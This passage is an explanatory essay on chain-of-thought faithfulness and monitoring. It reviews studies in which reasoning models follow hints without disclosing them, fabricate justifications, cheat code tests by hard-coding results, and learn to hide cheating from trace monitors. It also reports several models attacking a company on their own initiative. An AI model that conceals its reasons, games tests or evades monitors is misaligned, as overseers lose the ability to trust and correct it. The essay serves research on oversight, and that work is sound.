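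Jia and Mu found that early errors did the most damage when the model could continue reasoning. The model followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through. An early error has more steps to spread through, whereas a model forced to answer right after an error has no further steps in which to spread or repair it. There is decent evidence that late steps often matter less, but not that a judge can stop reading after a fixed point.

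### Learning from the wrong traces

Training experiments raise a more basic doubt about whether the content of the steps matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training traces came from A*, a search algorithm that expands the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. A program can therefore check every line the model writes.

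Some models learned from traces that matched their mazes, and others from traces that belonged to different mazes. The second group found paths about as well as the first and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning then improved the solutions without making the traces more valid, and trace length had little to do with how much computation a maze required. Kambhampati and colleagues draw on this line of work when they argue against reading traces as reasoning.

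The experiment shows that a model can learn this task without meaningful steps, but not that a model trained on meaningful steps ignores them. A trace from another maze doesn't help the model find the path, so training encourages it to ignore the trace's content.

Studies of larger, pretrained models give mixed results. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on deliberately corrupted long reasoning traces. Corrupting 70% of the digits lowered average accuracy by only 4.3 points, to 62%, but corrupting all of them lowered it to 2.7%. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps did far more harm than changing their content. The model could evidently learn to organise its reasoning from traces with many mistakes, perhaps because it already knew the arithmetic, but not from traces in which every number was wrong.

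*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on incorrect traces gave answers as good as or better than those of models fine-tuned on correct traces, but did worse on the intermediate steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces with wrong final answers can teach a model more than solutions written by people, partly because they are closer to what the model would write itself. Such traces may still contain mostly sound steps. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that the correctness of traces did matter when fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Its incorrect traces were those that led to wrong answers, so the model may have learned those answers too.

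None of this shows that a finished reasoning model can do without the content of its trace. Changing the traces of such models gives more direct evidence. In Ballon and colleagues' tests, random or unrelated text brought little or none of the usual benefit. The maze result is a good reason not to assume that a model used a readable trace as a reader would, but the stronger claim, that the model doesn't need the trace's content, doesn't seem to hold for finished reasoning models.

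### Which steps to judge as causes

To learn why a model gave an answer, an evaluator can start by asking for the answer without any reasoning. If the model confidently gives the same answer, the written steps probably did little to produce it. Judging the steps will then show whether the argument is sound, which may be all a student needs, but not why the model gave that answer.

If the reasoning did change the answer, the steps before the commitment boundary deserve most of the attention. Resampling can then identify the plans, doubts and corrections that changed the model's course. The calculations behind the answer also need checking, even if they score low on resampling, because on hard problems the model often follows a mistake in them. This supports interpreting "judging choices" widely rather than narrowly.

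Steps after the boundary, when the model has already settled on its answer, are unlikely to have caused that answer. An evaluator checking a proof still has to read them. A monitor should read them too, because they may show what the model plans to do next.

Customers of closed models can't run most of these tests, but they can compare answers with reasoning turned down or off where the developer allows it. They should be most skeptical of the displayed reasoning on questions the model can answer without reasoning.

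## Do the written steps disclose what influenced the answer?

A trace can contain no errors and help produce the answer, yet still leave out what decided it. Suppose a model usually answers 27 to the two-digit puzzle, but this time the prompt mentions an answer key that gives 36. The model writes out valid algebra and answers 36. A step judge would give the trace full marks, but nothing in it shows that the model would have answered 27 without the key.

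### The hint test

Researchers look for such omissions by asking a model the same question twice, the second time adding a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check the trace for a statement that the cue influenced the answer.

Suppose a test has 180 questions with four options each, and the cue always points to an option the model didn't choose at first. The results (invented here) might be:

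| After adding the cue | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | 110 |
| The answer moves to the cued option, and the trace admits the cue's influence | 15 |
| The answer moves to the cued option, and the trace doesn't admit it | 45 |
| The answer moves to one of the other two options | 10 |

Of the 60 traces where the answer changed to the cued option, 15 (25%) disclose the cue's influence. Some answers would have changed without the cue, because models don't always answer the same way twice. Ten answers changed to the other two options, about five to each, so about five probably changed to the cued option by chance. Excluding those five, which had no influence to disclose, gives a fairer estimate of 15 out of 55, or 27%.

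The test doesn't cover the 110 answers that stayed the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of instances, and many didn't mention the cue in those instances either. A cue can matter even when the answer doesn't change. In the test by Du and colleagues, the hint was an expert's opinion on 100 online posts. The model agreed with the expert on 37 of them without the hint, but even on those posts, the hint sharply reduced the number of steps the answer depended on.

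The hint test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin and colleagues. They gave models sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an endorsement by an authority. The blogger nostalgebraist recounts in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that the feature affected the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their chains of thought. Those chains were short, so it was unclear whether reasoning models would disclose more.

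### What reasoning models admit

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

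The team hoped that training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems would make it rely more on its reasoning and therefore disclose more. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, training rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it disclosed using the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead.

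Newer open-weight models vary widely in how often their traces acknowledge a hint that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 of them with the same six types of hint on 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Rates were lowest for hints that attributed an earlier answer to the model (35.5%) and hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9%).

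Acknowledgement rates depend on how cases are classified, so the rise from 39% to 89.9% should not be read as pure progress. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Disclosure depends even more on whether one reads the model's thinking or only its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hint only in their thinking in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%, which leaves about 32% in both. A customer who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

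### Cues that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but an agent that reads email or searches files gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared cues in these two places in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one of their scenarios, a county board must vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

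The researchers required more than a mention of the cue. The trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They used three rates:

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{answers that follow the cue}}{\text{all cued cases}}, \qquad \text{VCR} = \frac{\text{cue-following answers with a stated decision}}{\text{answers that follow the cue}},$$

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR}).$$

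UAR, the unverbalized adoption rate, is the share of all cued cases in which the answer follows the preference but the trace doesn't state the decision. In the invented example above, CFR is 60/180, VCR is 15/60 and UAR is 45/180, or 0.25.

All 15 open-weight models stated the decision more often for cues from the user than for the same cues from a tool, with a difference in VCR of 0.08 to 0.77. UAR was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool cues. The models also disclosed more when the cue summarised the preference than when they had to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

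The cue may not have influenced the answer in some of the silent cases. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that always took a side but ignored the cue would still match the cue half the time. The actual CFR was between 0.43 and 0.58. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, but an undecided model could still choose the cued side by chance.

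Instructions didn't reliably narrow the gap in UAR. Asking models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed it for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about the user's cues. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

The traces also helped a monitor only slightly. The monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, read transcripts from eight models and scored how far each answer catered to a preference. With the traces, it ranked a random case that followed the cue above a random one that did not 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The traces improved this by only one or two percentage points for cues from the user, and by no detectable amount for cues from tools.

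### Contradictions without a planted cue

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences on models' answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors went in the direction the model generally favoured on that kind of question.

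In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the trace the paper shows for this second question, the model argued that "south of" had no practical meaning for places so far apart. Neither trace mentioned a leaning towards "no".

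GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions may still be ambiguous, which could explain the best models' few failures. But the test doesn't detect any bias too weak to produce wrong answers.

Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, only the stated facts changed, as when a model gave the same film two release dates. But differences in recall can't explain the median of 18% of unfaithful pairs in which the facts stayed the same and the model changed its argument. The researchers also found that a model's internal states partly encoded the leaning before it began to reason.

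A step judge could be more useful against the other problem the paper found. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, models sometimes reached the right answer through a clearly illogical shortcut. One problem asks for which $n$ there are positive integers with $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every $n \ge 2$. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step invalid. Reasoning models took fewer such shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers.

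Arcuschin and colleagues take the later verdict as evidence that the model was aware of the flaw. That is possible, but recognising a bad step is often easier than avoiding it. Either way, the flaw appears in the written steps, so a competent judge of validity should find it.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model, an assumption it challenges partly because of results like those above. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an omitted hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. They argue that a trace can be incomplete without being false, because many factors shape a model's answer at once and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave some out.

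To test this idea, they sampled 128 responses per question. If $n$ responses follow the hint and $c$ of those mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen hint-following responses mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

This chance came close to 90% with 16 responses for a small Gemma model given a hint from a professor. It hardly rose for the small models when the hints were hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers.

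The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If each response had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would include at least one mention 81% of the time. This would be true whether the other traces were incomplete or misleading, so the rise doesn't show which they were. A monitor also usually has only one trace to read. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that tight token limits explain much of the failure to mention hints, but they sampled more traces rather than longer ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the traces that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did.

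Their better argument comes from swapping traces between prompts. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, the hint's direct effect and its effect through the trace are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)].$$

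Suppose a model assigns the hinted answer a probability of 0.1, given the plain question and the trace it wrote without the hint. If adding the hint to the question but keeping that trace raises the probability to 0.4, the hint's direct effect is 0.3. If keeping the plain question but using the trace written with the hint raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the effect through the trace is 0.4. In the actual results for the professor hint, the effect through traces that never mentioned it was clearly above zero in all three small models, and in some tests it exceeded the direct effect.

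Such traces evidently do sometimes affect the answer. But a one-sided argument for the professor's answer would have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the trace discloses what influenced the model. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omissions don't prove a trace false. But an incomplete trace can be as misleading as a false one to a reader who wants to know whether an outside opinion swayed the model.

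### Clues that take some working out

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation group METR asks whether a trace contains enough for a monitor to notice that a model is using a clue. The clues in Anthropic's test stated the answer, so a model could use them without writing anything down. METR wrote 131 clues, many of which required some calculation, and paired them with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and whose answers it couldn't guess from a list.

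METR also relaxed the standard, so that a trace passes if it states that the model used the clue or shows every major step in working the clue out. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a trace that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 passes, even if it gives a false source for the numbers. Among 21,272 traces where the model couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed.

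A second model then read each problem and trace, without the original prompt, and judged whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the traces that did and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught 99% even when the clue was trivial, presumably because a right answer to a very hard problem looks odd without a proper derivation. This would help less on easier problems. If only one trace in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the detector's alarms would be false.

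METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. More recent results are similar and didn't need that prompt. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models from six families on science questions they could usually answer. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders GPT-5.5's raw trace, so the summary they see may have left out some mentions of the hint. With hints that the models had to decode, the difference was at most 5 points.

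Models differ in which hints they can use without written work. One hint gave the position of the answer as the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. Most of the models needed to write out multiplications of this kind, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. Even when models could decode the hint without writing out the multiplication, their written steps didn't disclose its use in fewer than 30% of the cases where they followed it.

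### Following the information

A hint test has to be designed for each kind of influence. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general approach, in which the information that determines the answer should pass through the trace. For a prompt $P$, trace $C$ and answer $A$, they set three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace largely determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
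- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

To test completeness, they block the model's attention from the answer to the prompt and compute

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big).$$

Suppose the prompt for the two-digit puzzle contains a hint that the answer is 45. The trace derives 36, but the model answers 45 with probability 0.9 and 36 with probability 0.1. With the prompt blocked, it answers 45 with probability 0.2 and 36 with probability 0.8. The score would be zero if blocking the prompt made no difference. Here it is about 1.15, because the hint affected the answer without going through the trace.

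This score becomes unreliable when the model is nearly certain of its answer, so the researchers prefer a measure based on gradients. They estimate how strongly a small change to each token would affect the model's prediction of the answer. If these sensitivities add up to $G_P$ over the prompt, $G_C$ over the trace and $G_A$ over the answer, the prompt's share is

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

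A high share suggests that the answer depends heavily and directly on the prompt. In a validation test, Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints in 89.4% of the cases where they changed its answer, and R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3%. The gradient and entropy measures correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful, while a measure based on removing the trace reversed the order. With only two models, a useless measure would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

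More seriously, a trace can meet all three conditions without disclosing the hint. Suppose the hint leads the model to write a persuasive argument for 45. The argument then determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the argument changes the answer. The measures detect information that affects the answer without passing through the trace, but they can miss an unstated reason for what the model wrote in the trace.

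The same idea can guide training. One method leaves the model's responses and rewards unchanged but blocks the part of each update that would strengthen direct attention from the answer to the prompt. In one test task, a model could cheat at repairing code by hard-coding the results of the visible tests while its trace described searching for the bug. The researchers report that their methods made such cheating more visible in the trace and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

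### Training traces to predict other answers

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a trace for helping a reader predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Suppose a professor's remark in the prompt makes the model answer 45, but it would otherwise answer 36. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and predicts the answer without the remark. If the trace shows that the remark influenced the answer, the simulator can infer that the answer might change. If the trace instead presents a confident derivation of 45, the simulator will probably predict 45 and be wrong.

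Training starts with pairs of prompts, one with a cue and one without. The model answers both, and the simulator predicts the second answer from the first trace. If $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ are the original prompt, trace and answer, and $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the altered prompt and the model's answer to it, the simulator $g$ scores

$$F = \mathbf{1}\{g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\}.$$

When the simulator's prediction fails, the model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to make the prediction succeed. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The model may still defer to professors, because the method rewards only an accurate report of whether it did.

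For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the monitor's score on cues by about 35 points. The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers the monitor flags and the share of uninfluenced answers it doesn't flag, so a model can't score well by attributing every answer to a cue. For more general changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only two points.

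The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer, since training had used only cues in favor of one. The model may therefore have learned to report the kind of influence used in training more than to report whatever influences its answer.

### What a step judge can't see

Two models could write the same trace, word for word, in response to a prompt that quotes a professor, even if only one of them would have answered differently without the quotation. A judge who reads only the prompt and the trace can't tell which model the quotation influenced, however capable the judge is, because the models differ only in how they would have responded to another prompt.

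The judge has some chance of detecting a problem when a hidden influence leads to a wrong answer, because the argument for that answer usually contains a false or unsupported step. If the influence leads to a right answer, the trace may have no such flaw. Young cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so traces may omit influences most often when a step judge is least likely to detect a problem.

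Questions with several defensible answers are just as difficult. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can nudge a model's choices while the trace stays plausible and hard to fault on logic. In the refugee vote, a model could start from the cost to the county or from the refugees' needs, and every sentence it wrote could be sound either way. A judge who checks choice points can tell whether the choice was reasonable, but not why the model preferred it to another reasonable one. The post argues that such nudges could produce some harmful behaviour but wouldn't permit complex scheming, which is consistent with METR's results on clues that a model needs written work to use.

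To find a hidden influence, an evaluator can remove the suspected cue, reverse the question or change a detail that shouldn't matter, and run the model again. These comparisons often need only the answers, so customers who can't see raw traces can make them too. But they work only for influences that someone thinks to vary. Researchers found Gemini's leaning towards "no", which wasn't in the prompt, only by asking the same question in both directions many times.

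## What happens to reasoning that is rewarded or penalised?

When a judge's score is part of the reward, a model can raise that score by changing its reasoning or by changing only what it writes about it. The judge scores only the text, so either change can earn the same reward.

### Why a penalty favours silence

Suppose a model has to repair a program and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes a few visible tests. An honest repair succeeds 40% of the time. The model can also cheat by hard-coding the results that the tests expect, which always works if it plans the cheat in its trace. The developer then subtracts a penalty whenever a trace mentions cheating. With invented numbers, the average rewards are:

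| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cheats silently, if the cheat is simple | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cheats silently, if the cheat needs planning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A larger penalty makes open cheating less rewarding but changes nothing else in the table. If $p$ is the success rate of honest work and $q$ that of silent cheating, a large penalty favours honesty only when $q < p$. This holds when the cheat is too complicated to plan without writing it out. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons for monitoring traces, and this need to write is the more reliable one. Even then, the model could write its plan in words that the judge doesn't recognise.

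All of this can happen without the model intending to hide anything. Some of its traces mention the cheat and others don't, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever kind earned more reward.

### Less talk of cheating, but no less cheating

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment that showed this effect. When they penalised traces that mentioned cheating, the model stopped mentioning it but continued to cheat. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a later paper, describes the resulting traces as containing "bad behavior the monitor cannot detect".

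Google came across a similar case by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to cheating became 61% rarer, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

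If those features track cheating well, the figures imply the following for every 100 cases at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating the trace mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Cheating the trace doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent cheating roughly quadrupled, while open cheating fell by only about a tenth. A developer tracking only the vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had more than halved.

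In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the traces, talk about cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the traces to omit some of the cheating. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which might have grown anyway as the model learned what the tests rewarded. At the end of the penalised run, the traces still mentioned nearly two thirds of the cheating, so a monitor would have lost much but not all of its value.

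### Can a model hide its reasoning on purpose?

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, is more encouraging. The researchers asked whether a model could disguise its reasoning if it tried. They couldn't easily give models a realistic motive to hide something, so they tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning traces.

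The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters", "avoid these keywords" or "end each sentence with this word". The instruction applies to the trace and not just to the visible answer. A model's score is the share of traces in which it follows the instruction.

The team tested 13 reasoning models, and no frontier model scored above 15.4%. The lowest score was 0.1%. The models usually understood the instruction, since they often noted in the trace that they were breaking it but kept doing so. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold as a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only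 slightly. The researchers also used an automated search to find prompts that increased control, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

OpenAI finds this reassuring because a model that can't keep a given word out of its trace may also be unable to keep a plan out. But a chemistry problem is hard to work through without the word "electron", whereas a model can often drop a remark about its motives without affecting its calculations. The test could therefore underestimate how well models can hide their plans or motives. OpenAI acknowledges that its instructions are only a proxy, and that it doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay low.

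Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is already an exception. According to Cheng, it has more control over its reasoning traces than any other current model, and nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. Developers evidently can't assume that every reasoning model has low control over its traces.

The study is compatible with Google's accident, because training can change a habit that a model can't change on request. A person who can't stop saying "um" when asked may still lose the habit after months of correction. OpenAI likewise warns that direct training pressure could make traces less monitorable even if models have little control over them. The study's results are therefore reassuring about models that might try to evade a monitor while in use, but they don't show that it is safe to score traces during training.

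### Is a check on logic safer?

Baker's experiment and Google's accident both concerned cheating, but most process supervision rewards correct mathematics, where the written steps usually help produce the answer. If the reward leads the model to write 72 - 27 = 45 instead of 27, the later steps start from the right number and the answer is more likely to be right. The step reward and the answer reward then reinforce the same change. A line such as "Let's hard-code the tests" often contributes little to the result, so the model can omit it and do almost as well. When cheating increases the answer reward, a penalty on that line also conflicts with that reward, which gives the model an incentive to keep cheating without writing the line.

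Rewarding valid steps also has risks. For example, the model may stop writing the steps where it is most likely to make a mistake. In the two-digit puzzle, it could drop the guess of 27, write only the algebra, and get full marks. This trace would probably be better for a student, but a researcher would no longer see what the model had tried.

The more serious risk is when the real reason for an answer isn't a valid one. In the earlier example with an answer key in the prompt, a step judge would give full marks to algebra that hid the key's influence. If the model instead wrote, "The key gives 36, so I'll answer 36", a strict judge of mathematical validity should reject the step, because the key proves nothing about the digits. The validity reward would then unintentionally penalise the model for admitting the influence.

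Judging only the choice points wouldn't avoid this problem. An honest model would mention the key where it commits to 36, so this approach would put all the pressure there.

It is still unclear whether ordinary process supervision causes concealment in practice, and direct tests are hard to find. Uesato and colleagues found fewer flawed solutions after process supervision, but their raters judged only the text, so the result could reflect better reasoning or just better write-ups. DeepSeek's later work on proofs rewarded the finished proof, not the trace. Korbak and colleagues warned that rewarding valid steps might make traces less faithful, and called for more research. Google's accident isn't evidence that PRMs teach concealment, since its penalty was aimed at something else. But most studies of PRMs measure accuracy and would not have detected concealment.

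### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Reasoning can also disappear from the trace even when the trace is neither rewarded nor penalised. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique is recurrent depth, the repeated use of layers described earlier.

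A deeper model has to write less. Suppose a calculation takes $N$ operations that must happen one after another, and the model can do $d$ of them for each token it writes. It then needs at least about $N/d$ tokens. If $d$ is 100, a calculation with 2,000 such operations needs about 20 tokens, and doubling $d$ reduces this to 10.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. In effect, he argued that OpenAI had used it sparingly enough to keep the traces useful.

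If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of any long calculation. But the figure covers only what the model must write, and monitors also rely heavily on text that models write out of habit. Extra depth matters most for short pieces of reasoning, because a calculation that used to need one intermediate note may now need none. In the example of the failing program, extra depth would raise $q$, the success rate of silent cheating, and so make a penalty on traces more likely to backfire. Comparing a monitor's performance on Astra and on an earlier model would be more informative than the depth alone.

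Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*). He said OpenAI would publish more about the architecture later and that strengthening monitoring was a core aim of its research.

The critics worried mostly about future models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessors. He objected that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy monitorability altogether (reproduced from TechCrunch in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave Kahn an example of what would be lost. When several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face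 on their own initiative in July 2026, reading their traces was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

### Keeping scores out of training

OpenAI says it is committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it also planned to report in its system cards how monitorable each model's traces are and how much control the model has over them. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning either, and Dragan and Popa use the accident to explain why.

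Developers have found these policies hard to carry out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate mistake had exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The post adds that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable traces in its case for the models' safety, so preserving them wasn't a top priority.

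OpenAI later disclosed the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect trace grading automatically, and a scan of earlier training runs found graders that could read the traces. These graders scored 1.5% of the responses in the affected part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training.

Some checks take little effort. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the chance of seeing at least one of them is over 99.9%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%, so rare leaks need another method. Developers can change the trace, leave the rest of the response unchanged, and see whether the reward changes.

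It is harder to tell how much damage a leak has done. OpenAI found that the traces had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar monitorability score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the added concern. But the reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the models learned not to mention something alarming, such as a goal of gaining power.

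Because the training is so large, even a small effect could involve many tokens. Suppose a run has ten trillion tokens, graders can see the trace in 1.5% of them, and seeing the trace changes their verdict 1% of the time. OpenAI's tests could miss an effect that small, yet it would cover 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI also ran experiments in which larger amounts of trace grading did not change certain properties of the text, such as how confident it sounds. The reviewer accepts those results but argues that other properties may change faster. For example, rare admissions of bad motives could disappear without changing a general monitorability score.

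Hiding the traces from every grader wouldn't remove all the pressure on them, because a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces as well. Korbak and colleagues had warned of this effect, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies a second. The answer follows from the trace, so a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and rewarding the answer therefore also reinforces the trace. The paper offers a countermeasure for each effect.

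Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, suspects that this kind of indirect pressure matters more than the accidents. He guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because they don't sharply separate thinking from output and sometimes think in the answer itself.

### An experiment to separate the two checks

To find out whether rewarding valid steps causes concealment, researchers could train copies of one open-weight reasoning model on the same tasks. Some tasks would offer a way to cheat, such as visible tests that the model can hard-code or an answer key in the prompt. Hidden tests and reruns without the key would show how often each copy cheated, so nobody would have to rely on its traces for that. Besides the reward for the final answer, the copies would receive:

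| Copy | Reward or penalty on the trace |
|---|---|
| Baseline | none |
| Intentions | a penalty for mentioning the cheat |
| Strict validity | a reward for valid steps, with "the key gives 36" counted as invalid |
| Tolerant validity | the same reward, but with open mention of the key left unscored |
| Control | a reward for a harmless feature, such as short sentences |

The pressure on the trace would have to be about equally strong in the last four copies. Redwood Research suggests measuring this pressure as the change in a grader's reward when the grader can see the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

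The main result would be the share of each copy's cheating responses that don't mention the cheating. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11% to 20%, the researchers would need about 265 cheating responses from each copy. They should also train each copy several times.

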